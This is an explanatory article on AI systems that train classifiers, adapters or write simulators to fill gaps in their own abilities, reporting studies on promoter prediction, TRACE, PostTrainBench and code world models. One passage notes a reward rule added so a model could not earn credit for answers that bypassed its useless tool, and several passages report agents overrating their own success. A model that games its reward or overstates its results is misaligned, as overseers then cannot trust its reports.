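# AI systems that build or train specialist tools to fill gaps in their own capabilities

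## What it means to fill a capability gap by building a tool

A general-purpose AI system, such as a large language model, does some tasks badly when it answers directly. It can sometimes do better by writing a computer program, training a small single-purpose machine-learning model, or running an automated search for a solution. Researchers study this under several names, including tool creation, automated machine learning and automated post-training. Each approach extends the system's abilities to tasks that it cannot do itself but can make a tool for, which is roughly what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "indirect reach". Here, the *builder* is the general system that makes the tool, a *specialist tool* is the program or narrow model it makes, and a *capability gap* is a task that the builder does badly without such a tool.

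### A model that cannot read DNA

A promoter is a stretch of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene. Small neural networks trained on DNA sequences can tell promoters from other DNA fairly well, but language models mostly cannot. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested whether open-weight models from the Qwen3.5 family could identify the promoters among 613 human DNA sequences. On its own, the model did no better than guessing, with a Matthews correlation coefficient of −0.030 (a perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores about 0).

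They then gave the same models a computer with a graphics processor and a copy of DNABERT-2, a network that other researchers had trained on DNA in general but not on promoters. The models had to prepare the data, train DNABERT-2 further to recognise promoters, and run it on the 613 sequences. The average score rose to 0.625. Wiedmann and colleagues got 0.746 when they did the same job themselves. An average run took 278 seconds and cost about 12 cents in model use.

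The 0.625 covers only the 89% of runs that finished in time, and a quarter of all runs came with a full recipe for the task, so it does not measure what a model achieves entirely on its own. Still, the models went from guessing to performing close to the specialist's level by building a new classifier during each run.

Other tests also find that language models are weak at this when they answer directly. In *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five proprietary models from the second half of 2025 on promoter questions. Their coefficients were between 0.16 and 0.31, while the best science-specific model in the comparison reached 0.48. In *GenomeQA*, Long, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that models of the same generation beat chance, but not by much. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 70.6% of yes-or-no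 questions about promoters and enhancers, where guessing would get 50%. These models have learned a good deal about promoters but are poor at reading the sequence they are given. When Long, Hou and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro by cause, nearly half came from relying too heavily on familiar short patterns, and in 13% the model lost track of the letters and cited pieces of sequence that were not in the input.

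### Agents and harnesses

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To train DNABERT-2, it has to work as an *agent*, which means it repeatedly reads the current state, chooses an action and sees what happened. The software that runs this loop is the *harness*. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four things that a harness must supply during a task: the loop, an interface to tools such as files and commands, a way to manage what stays in the model's limited working text, and controls such as limits and checks.

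Whether an AI system succeeds in building a tool can depend on its harness. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues had agents train small language models, then scored the trained models. Those trained by GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 when the agent ran in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7 when it ran in an open-source one, barely above the 7.5 that the small models scored before any training. A claim that a model can or cannot build something is therefore a claim about the model and its harness together.

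### Borrowing a tool and building one

Many capability gaps close without anyone building a tool. *Knowledge before Reasoning* (2026) reports on five general models that had to give the full classification of an enzyme from its sequence. With the sequence alone, they were right 6% of the time on average. Given retrieved evidence about the enzymes, but no training, the best of them matched specialist models on most of the test. This counts as borrowing because the knowledge was already available and the model only had to retrieve it.

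An AI system builds a tool when no existing tool can do the task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, similarly describes tool creation as writing new functions when the existing ones are insufficient. Much practical work mixes building with borrowing. The promoter agents, for example, borrowed DNABERT-2's general knowledge of DNA and built the promoter classifier on top of it. A workable test is whether anything available before the run could already do the task. DNABERT-2 could not, so the promoter case counts as building. Another task set by Wiedmann and colleagues, predicting how RNA molecules fold, counts as borrowing because the agents had a model that already predicted which bases pair up, and they only had to run it properly and tidy its output.

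A system that only borrows tools is limited to those other people have made, whereas one that builds its own can in principle take on tasks that nobody has made a tool for, provided it can get what the tool requires.

### Three routes to a new tool

*Writing software* suits tasks whose rules someone can state. For example, a language model that miscounts the letters in a long string can write a few lines of code that count them exactly. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early arrangement, LATM, in which a powerful model writes a tool once and a cheaper model then uses it many times. Other systems write a tool for the task at hand and then discard it. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) contrasts this approach with Voyager, an agent that keeps its programs in a growing library. A tool that runs once is not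 necessarily a good one, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) warns that a newly made tool is often "a brittle script, not a reliable function".

*Training a narrow model* suits tasks where nobody can write down the rules but examples exist. For instance, nobody has a short list of rules that picks out promoters, but biologists have labelled many sequences that a network can learn from. The builder may start from nothing, choosing a design for the network and writing the training code. More often it uses *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on data for a narrower purpose. Fine-tuning can alter every weight in the model (the weights are the numbers that training adjusts), or it can leave them all alone and train a small set of added weights, known as an *adapter*. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA. In *NKI-Agent* (2026), a project on writing code for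 specialised chips, the adapter had 26.7 million weights, or 0.09% of the model it was attached to. An adapter that small is easy to store and swap. Ge (2026), in *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)*, let an agent switch between adapters in the middle of a task, and the agent then solved made-up coding problems that it had failed before.

A model can be trained without worked examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score comes from an *evaluator*, which can be any procedure that supplies one, such as a set of software tests, a simulator, a laboratory experiment, or a file of answers that the learner never sees. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes the training of a coding agent with a very simple evaluator, which gave an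 attempt 1 if it passed all the task's tests and 0 otherwise. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) needed a more careful rule because the model was learning to write tools. The model received credit for a right answer only when the answer came from a working call to the tool. Without that condition, it could have been rewarded for reasoning its way to the answer in text, even if the tool was useless.

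*Automated search* depends even more on the evaluator. The builder sets up a loop that proposes candidates, scores them and makes new ones from the best. Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentomics-ML*, describe one such system, AIDE, which arranges whole machine-learning solutions in a tree and keeps refining the promising branches. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), language-model agents repeatedly adjusted small networks, reaching at best 92.83% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, against a baseline of 79.88%. A search may produce a program or a trained model, so this route overlaps with the other two. It differs in that the builder need not know how to write the solution, as long as there is a way to tell better candidates from worse ones.

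### How much of the gap a tool closes

Three scores are enough to measure the effect of a tool. Let B be the builder's score when it answers directly, S its score with the tool, and R the score of a reference specialist, usually the best model that human experts have made for the task. The share of the gap closed, in the form that Wiedmann and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, is

G = (S − B) / (R − B).

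Suppose a builder scores 20 by itself and 65 with its tool, and the reference specialist scores 80. The gap is 80 − 20 = 60 points, and the tool makes up 65 − 20 = 45 of them, so G = 45/60 = 0.75. G is 0 if the tool changes nothing, 1 if it matches the specialist, and negative if it makes the builder worse. For the promoter task, G is (0.625 + 0.030) / (0.746 + 0.030), or 0.844.

The formula works only if R is larger than B. If they are equal, it divides by zero. If the specialist is worse than the builder, there is no gap to close, and the formula gives a meaningless result that looks plausible. On a set of astronomy questions, the model that Wiedmann and colleagues used was right 96.7% of the time by itself, while the available astronomy specialist was right 67.1% of the time. Agents with access to the specialist averaged 68.5%. Both differences in the formula are then negative, so G is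 about 0.95, a nearly perfect score, even though accuracy was 28 points lower with the tool. Wiedmann and colleagues therefore leave G undefined in this case.

A value above 1 means that the new tool beats the reference, which may reflect a real advance or a weak reference. Martinek and colleagues built an agent that trains classifiers for DNA and RNA, and the best published human-made model beat it on five of their six datasets. On the sixth, which concerns enhancers in fruit flies, the agent's best run reached 0.736 accuracy and the published model 0.586. They did not measure how well the language model classifies these sequences directly, so G can't be calculated, though any B below 0.586 would put it above 1. But the published model was a weak reference, since six of the language models they tried also beat 0.586 with training code written in a single attempt and no chance to fix mistakes.

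A very low B can also distort G. One task in Wiedmann and colleagues' study was to estimate how far the light of distant galaxies has shifted towards red. The task's score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for giving every galaxy the average value. The model alone scored −2.701 and the specialist 0.753. Agents averaged −0.109, still worse than giving every galaxy the average, yet their mean G was 0.75. They had covered three quarters of the distance from the model's score to the specialist's, but most of that distance lay below 0. G is therefore hard to interpret without S.

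B is also not a fixed property of a model. Long and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's score on their multiple-choice DNA questions rose from 43.97% to 52.30% when it was allowed to reason before answering. If the builder in the worked example could raise its own score from 20 to 35 in a similar way, the same tool, still scoring 65, would close 30 of 45 points, and G would fall from 0.75 to 0.67. Underestimating the builder's own ability therefore makes its tools look better than they are.

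### Building well and closing a gap

Showing that a system can build a specialist doesn't show that the specialist extends what the system can do. Rank and colleagues had agents train four small language models for seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice, with ten hours on a single H100 processor for each pairing of model and test. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' weighted average score from 7.5 to 23.2. The official versions, which the models' own developers had trained for general use, scored 51.1. Part of the agent's gain probably came from teaching the models to follow the answer format, since the untrained models reached 18.1 when the prompt included a few worked examples.

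This is good evidence of skill at building models. An agent found data, wrote training code, dealt with crashes and produced a better model than the one it started with. But every comparison is with other small models, not with Opus 4.6 itself, so the results don't show that the agent filled a gap in its own capabilities. One of the seven tests consists of school arithmetic problems. The models that Opus 4.6 trained got 41% of them right, and Opus 4.6 could surely have done better by answering them itself. The most impressive single result has the same problem. An agent trained a small model to score 89% on a test of calling functions correctly, against 67% for Google's official version, but the agent was already calling functions itself to do the training.

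So a tool closes a capability gap only when S is higher than B, with B measured fairly and on the same questions. The promoter classifier meets this standard, but the small language models in PostTrainBench very likely don't, at least on the easier tests, however well the agents trained them. They might still be worth having because small models are cheap to run, and saving money is the purpose of an arrangement like LATM. But a cheaper way of doing what the builder could already do doesn't give it a new ability, so claims that a system has acquired one should rest on evidence that S is higher than B.

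### From the gap to a checked tool

Building a tool takes five steps, each of which can fail separately: finding the gap, choosing how to fill it, obtaining data or rules, using compute, and checking the result.

The promoter task includes all of them on a small scale. The builder first has to notice that its own answers about DNA are no better than guesses, even though its wrong answers are fluent and show no sign of error. It then has to recognize that it must train a classifier, because neither a written rule nor DNABERT-2 as it stands will do. Training requires correctly labelled sequences and processor time, in this case minutes on one graphics processor, though other specialists need far more. Finally, the builder has to check the classifier, which poses a problem that ordinary software testing does not. A builder that cannot tell promoters from other DNA cannot judge its classifier's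 answers by reading them, so it needs an outside check, such as labelled sequences that it kept out of the training.

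## Finding the missing skill and choosing between building, borrowing and doing without

An agent's failure at a task rarely shows by itself which skill was missing. A customer-service agent that refunds the wrong card may have misread the order, or it may have read it correctly but passed the wrong card number to the refund tool. These mistakes need different fixes, so the builder has to identify the missing skill before it can decide whether that skill is worth building a new tool for.

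### Diagnosing a gap from failed attempts

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) automates this diagnosis for agents that already have many scored attempts. A language model attempts a set of tasks, and the system sorts the attempts into successes and failures. An analysis agent then reads the attempts and draws up a fixed list of candidate skills. It rereads the attempts and labels each skill in each attempt as not needed, present (needed and used) or lacking (needed but not used).

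From these labels TRACE computes an error rate for each skill, separately for failed and successful attempts:

error rate = attempts that lack the skill / attempts that need the skill

It keeps a skill if the error rate is at least 20 percentage points higher on failed attempts than on successful ones, and if at least 10% of all failed attempts lack the skill. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts, of which 60 failed and 40 succeeded:

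| Skill | Lacking, of failed attempts that need it | Lacking, of successful attempts that need it | Difference | Share of all 60 failures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the refund rules | 18 of 30 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 40 points | 30% | Keep |
| Confirming the customer's name | 20 of 40 (50%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 10 points | 33% | Drop |
| Converting currencies | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 80 points | 7% | Drop |

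Training the customer-name skill would probably prevent few failures. More failed attempts lack it than any other skill, but the agent skips it almost as often when it succeeds. Currency conversion separates failures from successes better, but it comes up too rarely to be worth training.

Kang and colleagues define a skill as something that certain tasks cannot be completed without, so in principle no successful attempt at those tasks should lack it. If many successful attempts are marked as lacking a skill, either the labels are wrong or the skill was optional, and comparing failures with successes filters out such cases. The comparison does not prove that a missing skill caused the failures. An agent that misreads an order early on may never get to checking the refund rules, and could then be marked as lacking both skills even if the misreading alone caused the failure.

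The diagnosis is at least repeatable. Ten separate runs of the analysis on τ²-Bench, which tests agents on customer requests for an airline and a shop, all identified the same three weaknesses: reading structured records, finishing requests with several parts, and checking whether the rules allow an action. Eight of the ten also identified a fourth, passing the right details to tools.

### A practice environment and an adapter for each skill

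For every skill that TRACE keeps, another agent writes a synthetic training environment, a program that makes up tasks, simulates the customer and the company's records, and scores the result. The tools have the same names and formats as in the real setting, but success depends mainly on the one skill. To practise reading records, for example, the model has to find a particular flight or product among many similar ones. It earns 1 if it leaves the database in the correct state and tells the customer the right information, 0.3 if only the database is right, and 0 otherwise. Because a low score points to one skill, it is more useful for training than a failed customer request, which could have many causes.

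TRACE trains a separate adapter in each environment by reinforcement learning. A small component called a gate then learns to choose one adapter for each token (a word or part of a word). The gate accounts for much of the improvement on τ²-Bench. The original model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, completed 32.9% of the tasks. It completed 40.3% with the best single adapter, 39.6% with all the adapters merged into one, and 48.2% with the gate.

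Kang and colleagues compared TRACE with other methods on similar training budgets. Reinforcement learning directly on the τ²-Bench tasks reached 37.8%. GEPA, which improves the model's instructions rather than its weights, reached 39.6% when it started from TRACE's list of missing skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, TRACE raised the model's success rate from 26% to 41%, while the best competing method reached 32.6%. With a stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the gains were smaller, at 9.1 points on τ²-Bench and 5.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

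SWE-bench Verified is a cleaner test than τ²-Bench because TRACE used a separate set of coding problems both to find the missing skills and to train. For τ²-Bench, it diagnosed the skills from failed attempts at the benchmark itself. The τ²-Bench adapters also carried over only partly to ToolSandbox, another test of tool use. They raised the model's average partial score there from 0.411 to 0.482, but it completed just 20 of 129 tasks perfectly, against 19 without them. TRACE still meets the standard for closing a capability gap, since the model does better on the same questions with the adapters than without them.

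The system named the missing skills and wrote the training environments itself, but Kang and colleagues supplied the tasks and success labels, set the thresholds and fixed the order of the steps. They also gave the agent that writes the environments detailed instructions, including the program's interface, a recommended reward formula and a target difficulty at which the untrained model solves about 30 to 60% of the tasks. The results show that language models can diagnose gaps and write training tasks within a loop that people designed. They are much weaker evidence that a model would set up such a loop unprompted.

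TRACE can also only fix a gap by training an adapter, so it will sometimes train one where a simpler fix would do. One gap it found on ToolSandbox was in working out dates. The model guessed a date instead of using its tool for converting computer timestamps into calendar dates, and so set a reminder in the past. An instruction to use the tool might have been enough. On τ²-Bench, better instructions alone produced 6.7 points of the 15.3-point gain.

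### Choosing a specialist and making it work

The promoter experiment described earlier was part of a larger study of this choice. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents a computer holding up to four published specialist models, each with a short note that named the model and linked to its paper and code. The agents had to decide which model to use, if any, and write the code to run it.

The study varied how much the agents knew about the task, whether they wrote out their reasoning, how firmly their instructions told them to check their work, how much time they had, and how large a language model they ran on. This gave 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. Five runs of each on four tasks made 8,640 runs, and follow-up experiments with other models and an added scoring tool brought the total to 18,240. These are the averages for the main experiments:

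| Task | What the agent should do | Runs finished | Model alone | Specialist | Agents | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift of galaxies | Prepare images for the specialist | 76.3% | −2.701 | 0.753 | −0.109 | 0.750 |
| Promoter prediction | Fine-tune DNABERT-2 | 89.3% | −0.030 | 0.746 | 0.625 | 0.844 |
| RNA folding | Turn the specialist's output into valid structures | 61.7% | 0.000 | 0.735 | 0.628 | 0.854 |
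| Astronomy questions | Decline the specialist | 95.3% | 0.967 | 0.671 | 0.685 | Undefined |

The agents' scores and the figures for the gap closed include only finished runs. This makes the results look better than they would otherwise, especially for RNA folding, where more than a third of runs ran out of time. Each task has its own measure, so scores cannot be compared between rows.

On the three tasks where a specialist helps, agents ran the correct one in about 95 to 99% of runs and hardly ever ran a wrong one. But they had only a few candidates to choose from, all labelled, so this is weak evidence of whether an agent could find a suitable model among the thousands that researchers have published.

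Using the specialist correctly was harder. On the redshift task, more than half of the finished runs failed to clearly beat predicting the average value for every galaxy. The specialist needs images with a particular brightness adjustment and crop, and agents often got this wrong. With a full recipe, every finished run matched the specialist's score of 0.753. Promoter prediction was the only task that required training a model, and it was also the most reliable, with only 0.5% of finished runs failing to clearly beat guessing. So training a new tool is not always harder than borrowing a finished one, although four tasks are too few to show which is usually harder.

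The astronomy task tested whether agents could avoid using a specialist they didn't need. The language model did better by itself than the specialist, AstroSage, so it only had to write down its own answers. Yet 99.8% of the runs used AstroSage, even though the instructions said that the available models might not be relevant. Accuracy fell from 69.9% when agents got no extra information to 61.7% when they got a full recipe for running AstroSage. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents may assume that a specialist must be better than a general model, or may never test their own answers.

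A follow-up gives some support to the second explanation. Agents could score their answers against the correct ones at any time, so submitting their own answers once would have shown them how much better their own answers were. Accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.5% for one model and from 67.7% to 72.1% for another.

### Why repeated runs differed and information mattered

Wiedmann and colleagues ran every configuration five times, so they could separate the effect of the configuration from chance. They looked at the three tasks where the specialist is better and counted only runs that clearly beat the trivial score. About 46% of the variation in scores came from differences between configurations, and the other 54% from differences between runs of the same configuration. With the failed attempts included, the share from differences between runs rises to about 61%.

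This is probably because language models choose their words partly at random, and small differences early in a run can lead to quite different code. One run might prepare the data correctly while another, with identical settings, skips a step and builds everything else on the mistake. A single attempt is therefore poor evidence of whether a builder can make a tool, or how reliably.

Information had the largest effect of the settings. Each setting's effect was measured as the difference in results between its best and worst levels, divided by the typical spread of repeated runs. Across the three tasks, this was 1.45 to 1.93 for information, 0.17 to 1.25 for model size, and 0.14 to 0.26 for time. More time could also make results worse. On the redshift task, agents without extra information averaged −0.429 with five minutes and −0.713 with twenty, probably because they spent the additional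 time on a wrong approach.

This ranking depends on the range of each setting. The highest level of information was a complete recipe, so someone had already solved the hardest part of the problem, while the time limit varied only from five to twenty minutes. The ranking also changed with the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, time mattered most on all three tasks and information came second. The results do show that many failures came from not knowing how to run the specialist, and that a larger model or more time often didn't make up for this.

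### Weighing the gain against the cost

A tool that works may still not be worth making. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning gives a simple rule for deciding:

net gain = n × p × v × (S − B) − C

Here n is the number of times the builder will use the tool, p is the chance that the tool works, and v is the value of one more correct answer. S and B are the shares of correct answers with and without the tool, and C is the cost of making and checking the tool. The builder should choose the option with the highest net gain. Doing without a tool has a net gain of zero, so it is the best choice when every alternative would cost more than it brings in.

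Take an invented example. A general model identifies plant diseases from photographs and is right 60% of the time, and each additional correct answer is worth $0.10. An existing specialist is right 75% of the time and costs $20 to set up and check. A newly trained one would be right 90% of the time, but it would cost $250, including labelled photographs for testing, and has only a 70% chance of working. The net gains are

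- borrowing: n × 0.15 × $0.10 − $20 = $0.015n − $20
- building: n × 0.7 × 0.30 × $0.10 − $250 = $0.021n − $250

For 1,000 photographs, building and borrowing both lose money, so the model should do without. For 10,000, borrowing gains $130 while building loses $40. For 100,000, building gains $1,850 and borrowing $1,480. Building becomes the better choice at about 38,000 photographs.

The same rule helps explain why the promoter classifier was such a good candidate. Building it took little work because other researchers had already done the hard work of training DNABERT-2 and labelling promoters. Without the labels, C would be far larger.

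### Gaps that the model does not notice

The rule depends on estimates of B and p, and a builder can get both wrong. Suppose the model in the example estimates its own accuracy at 85% when it is really 60%. The existing specialist, at 75%, then looks worse than no tool. A new specialist seems to add only 5 percentage points of accuracy, so the model would have to identify more than 71,000 photographs to recover the cost of building it. With only 10,000 to identify, the model does without a specialist and misses the $130 it would have gained by borrowing one.

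Overconfidence in its building skill has the opposite effect. If the model assumes p is 1 instead of 0.7, building starts to look better than borrowing at about 15,000 photographs, well before it actually is.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine programming contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some models, including several Claude Sonnet models, declined more contracts after a few failures, and their profits rose. They had mostly become more cautious, though, and were only slightly better at telling which contracts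 they could complete.

Later models make similar errors on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks and then asked the same models to review the results. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its solutions a 73% chance of being right on average, but only 35% were. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Asking several models for a prediction before the work began didn't help much. All three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

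Weaker models tend to be worse at predicting their own success, at least on the command-line tasks studied in *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026). GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41. On one task, both models estimated their chance of success at 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. If this pattern holds more widely, the models with the most gaps in their capabilities are also the least likely to detect them.

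Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating a confidence that matched the outcomes of its attempts. In a simulated household environment, its calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Recognising the task is more useful for deciding whether to build a tool. But the model learned this from thousands of scored steps in a familiar environment, so the result does not show that it would notice a gap in an unfamiliar subject.

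Records of past results may be a better guide than a model's own estimate. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a coding task, before an agent starts. Given one task that the agent will complete and one that it will fail, the predictor ranks them correctly about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested scored between 53% and 64% before starting work, though on different, harder tasks.

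Nearly all of this evidence concerns software and simulated environments, and none of it covers the strongest models of autumn 2026. It still suggests that a builder should measure B rather than rely on its own estimate. This can take little work when correct answers are available. A model that guesses on 50 labelled DNA sequences, half of them promoters, will get about 25 right, while one that is 80% accurate would almost never score that low. For a task with no labelled examples and no record of earlier attempts, the builder can't run such a test and may never look for a tool.

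## Writing software that does what the model cannot do directly

A language model can write a program that does something the model can't, much as a person can write a program that multiplies thousand-digit numbers. Whoever writes the program only has to describe each step correctly. The computer then carries out the steps exactly, stores every intermediate result and repeats the steps millions of times.

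A model that works through a long problem in text is less reliable than a program written to solve it. If the model follows a 31-move solution to a puzzle and has a 99% chance of updating the board correctly at each move, its chance of making no mistakes is 0.99³¹, or about 73%. At 95% per move, it is about 20%. These figures assume the model already has a solution, and finding one is harder.

### A puzzle that a short program can solve

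The 3×3 sliding-tile puzzle has eight numbered tiles and an empty square. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty square, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. The tiles and the empty square can be arranged in 9! = 362,880 ways, but sliding can reach only half of them, 181,440. This is because every slide swaps the empty square with a tile. To return to where it started, the empty square must move up as often as down and left as often as right, so the number of swaps is even. Exchanging just two tiles takes an odd number of swaps, so no series of slides can do it.

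A program can solve the puzzle by *breadth-first search*. It lists every position one move from the start, then every position two moves away, and so on, skipping any it has already listed. The first time the solved position appears, the program has found a shortest solution because it has already checked every closer position. No reachable position is more than 31 moves from the solved one, so the search always ends. Writing this program requires only the rules and the search method, so a model can write it without being able to solve the puzzle itself.

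The same program is impractical for the 4×4 version, which has 16!/2, or about 10¹³, reachable positions. At a million positions per second, it could check every position of the 3×3 puzzle in a fifth of a second, but the 4×4 puzzle would take about 121 days. Storing each position in eight bytes would require 84 terabytes of memory. A computer ten times faster would still need 12 days and the same amount of memory.

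A better algorithm avoids most of this work by estimating how far each position is from the solution. For every tile, the program counts the rows and columns between the tile and its proper place, then adds up the counts. Each move shifts one tile by one square, so a position with a total of 40 needs at least 40 more moves. If the program took 15 moves to get there, any solution that continues from there takes at least 55 moves. A search for solutions of up to 53 moves can therefore skip that position and the moves that would follow it.

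IDA* searches in this way with a limit that it gradually raises, and keeps only the current line of moves in memory. It still finds a shortest solution because the estimate is never too high, and it usually examines a tiny fraction of the 10¹³ positions. A builder that knew only breadth-first search would write a correct program that was useless for the 4×4 puzzle.

### Code world models

To search an unfamiliar game, the builder first needs a program that simulates it, which researchers call a *code world model*. Its code specifies which moves are legal, what each move does, when the game ends and who has won.

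Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write simulators for ten two-player games, four of which they had invented so that Gemini could not have seen them in training. For each game, Gemini received the rules in plain English and records of five matches played with random moves, and wrote a Python simulator that implemented a fixed list of functions.

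Software turned the recorded games into tests. Each test gave the simulator a recorded position and move and checked whether it produced the right next position, legal moves and score. When a test failed, Gemini received the error message and wrote a corrected version. The system kept several versions and usually repaired one that passed many tests or had been repaired only a few times. It stopped once a version passed every test, or after 500 calls to Gemini.

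A planner then used the finished simulator to choose moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*. Before each move, it ran 1,000 simulations from the current position, following moves that had done well so far or that it had rarely tried. When a simulation reached a new position, the planner usually estimated that position's value by playing ten games from there with random moves, then used the results to update its scores for the moves that led there. Lehrach and colleagues, rather than Gemini, supplied the planner, the testing software and the format for the simulator.

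The planner then played against Gemini itself, which had the same rules and the same five example games but chose its moves directly. These are the results for the five games without hidden information, combining 100 games as first player and 100 as second:

| Game | Won against Gemini | Wins because Gemini forfeited | Won–lost against a planner with the true rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 2.5% (the rest drawn) | 0 of 5 | All drawn |
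| Connect Four | 100% | 3 of 200 | 48.5%–51.5% |
| New tic-tac-toe variant | 91% | 0 of 182 | 62.5%–37.5% |
| New chess variant | 100% | 189 of 200 | 33.5%–30% |
| Backgammon | 100% | 200 of 200 | 7.5%–92.5% |

Players got no list of legal moves, and they forfeited if they attempted an illegal move, crashed or ran out of time. The perfect record in backgammon therefore shows only that Gemini couldn't get through a game without forfeiting. A much simpler tool that listed the legal moves might have prevented most of those forfeits. *AutoHarness* (2026) similarly argues that building a complete simulator is more work than necessary for complex games in which a fairly simple strategy is enough. Its system instead has the model write code that works alongside the model.

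Connect Four and the new tic-tac-toe variant are better evidence that the simulators helped, because Gemini lost nearly all of those games without forfeiting. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the Connect Four experiment with newer models from the GPT-5 family, and the planner with a self-written simulator again won, beating the same model playing directly by 29 games to 1. Model use for all the experiments in that paper cost about $2.

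Lehrach and colleagues also used the simulators to train small neural networks, which could then choose moves without searching. Each network trained on 10 million simulated moves. In Connect Four, the network beat Gemini in 92% of games when it went first but only 2% when it went second, and it lost every game to the tree-search planner. It had trained only against an opponent that moved at random, which may explain the uneven results.

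### Simulators that pass every test and still lose

The backgammon simulator correctly predicted 99.93% of the moves in a separate test, yet the planner using it lost 92.5% of its games to a planner with the true rules. Lehrach and colleagues describe the two planners as similarly good, but their figures for this game do not fit that description. The cause is unclear, but Aguilar Martín's experiments show how a planner can play badly even when its simulator is almost perfectly accurate.

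Aguilar Martín used a board game in which the player with more material wins if the game reaches its move limit. This rule decides only 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A simulator without the rule can therefore pass every test based on random games. It was also right about at least 98% of the positions that the planner looked at. Yet a planner using it scored 0.404 against an opponent with the full rules, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both sides had the full rules. Aguilar Martín measured this over 4,800 games with a hand-edited simulator that played the same way as a model-written one, then confirmed the effect with model-written simulators.

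A formula gives the expected harm from a rule that the tests might miss:

expected harm = c × (1 − r)ᴺ

Here c is the loss in score when the rule is missing, r is the chance that the rule comes up in a random game, and N is the number of random games in the test. In this example, c is 0.495 − 0.404 = 0.091 and r is 0.025. A test of five random games misses the rule 88% of the time, so the expected harm is 0.080. With a hundred games, the test misses it 8% of the time and the expected harm falls to 0.007.

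The formula assumes that the builder fixes a rule once a test exposes it, which may not happen. The GPT-5 models were good at turning written rules into code, but in Aguilar Martín's experiments they never worked out the missing rule from examples, even when the examples were chosen to show it. More test games would therefore have exposed the faulty simulator without helping the model repair it. Adding the missing rule to the written description worked better.

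### Games with hidden information

In most card games, a player cannot see the other players' cards, so the planner has to search over possible hands. For these games, Gemini also wrote an *inference function*, which takes what a player has seen and produces a possible history of the game, including the hidden cards. The planner samples many histories and searches from each. To test the function, the system replays a sampled history in the simulator and checks that the player would have seen the same things. This test shows that the history is possible, but not that it is likely.

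The planner's results were more mixed in games with hidden information than in games without it. In Quadranto, a new game, it won 83% of its games against Gemini, and only 16 of its 166 wins came from forfeits. It also earned more than Gemini in a bargaining game, but its results varied widely in Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker. In Hand of War, another new game, it won 34% and lost 59%, and 50 of its 118 losses came from its own forfeits. It even lost about 60% of its Hand of War games against an opponent that moved at random.

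The method failed on gin rummy. After 500 calls, Gemini's simulators still got only about 75% of test transitions right. Lehrach and colleagues think the complicated scoring at the end of a round was too hard to capture from a few examples. The planner with Gemini's simulator still beat Gemini by an average of more than 120 points per game, but only because Gemini forfeited almost every time. The same planner forfeited 94% of its games against a planner with the true rules. The tool therefore can't play gin rummy properly, even though S is well above B by the earlier measure.

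In these experiments, the five example games showed Gemini the hidden cards, although it could not see them during play. Lehrach and colleagues repeated the process with examples that showed only what one player could see. The inference functions became less accurate on new games, with accuracy in the bargaining game, for example, falling from 100% to 67%. The planner still won 70% of its Quadranto games, and it did better than before in Hand of War, winning 47.5% of games and losing 33.5%. Lehrach and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have benefited from being free to represent the game more simply.

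Mistakes about hidden information are also easy to miss. In one of Aguilar Martín's experiments, the model wrote a simulator for a version of tic-tac-toe that hides part of the board, but the written rules didn't mention that anything was hidden. The simulator predicted the result of every move correctly, yet its inference function found the right set of possible boards only 18% of the time. Tests of moves could not detect this mistake because they don't check what each player can see.

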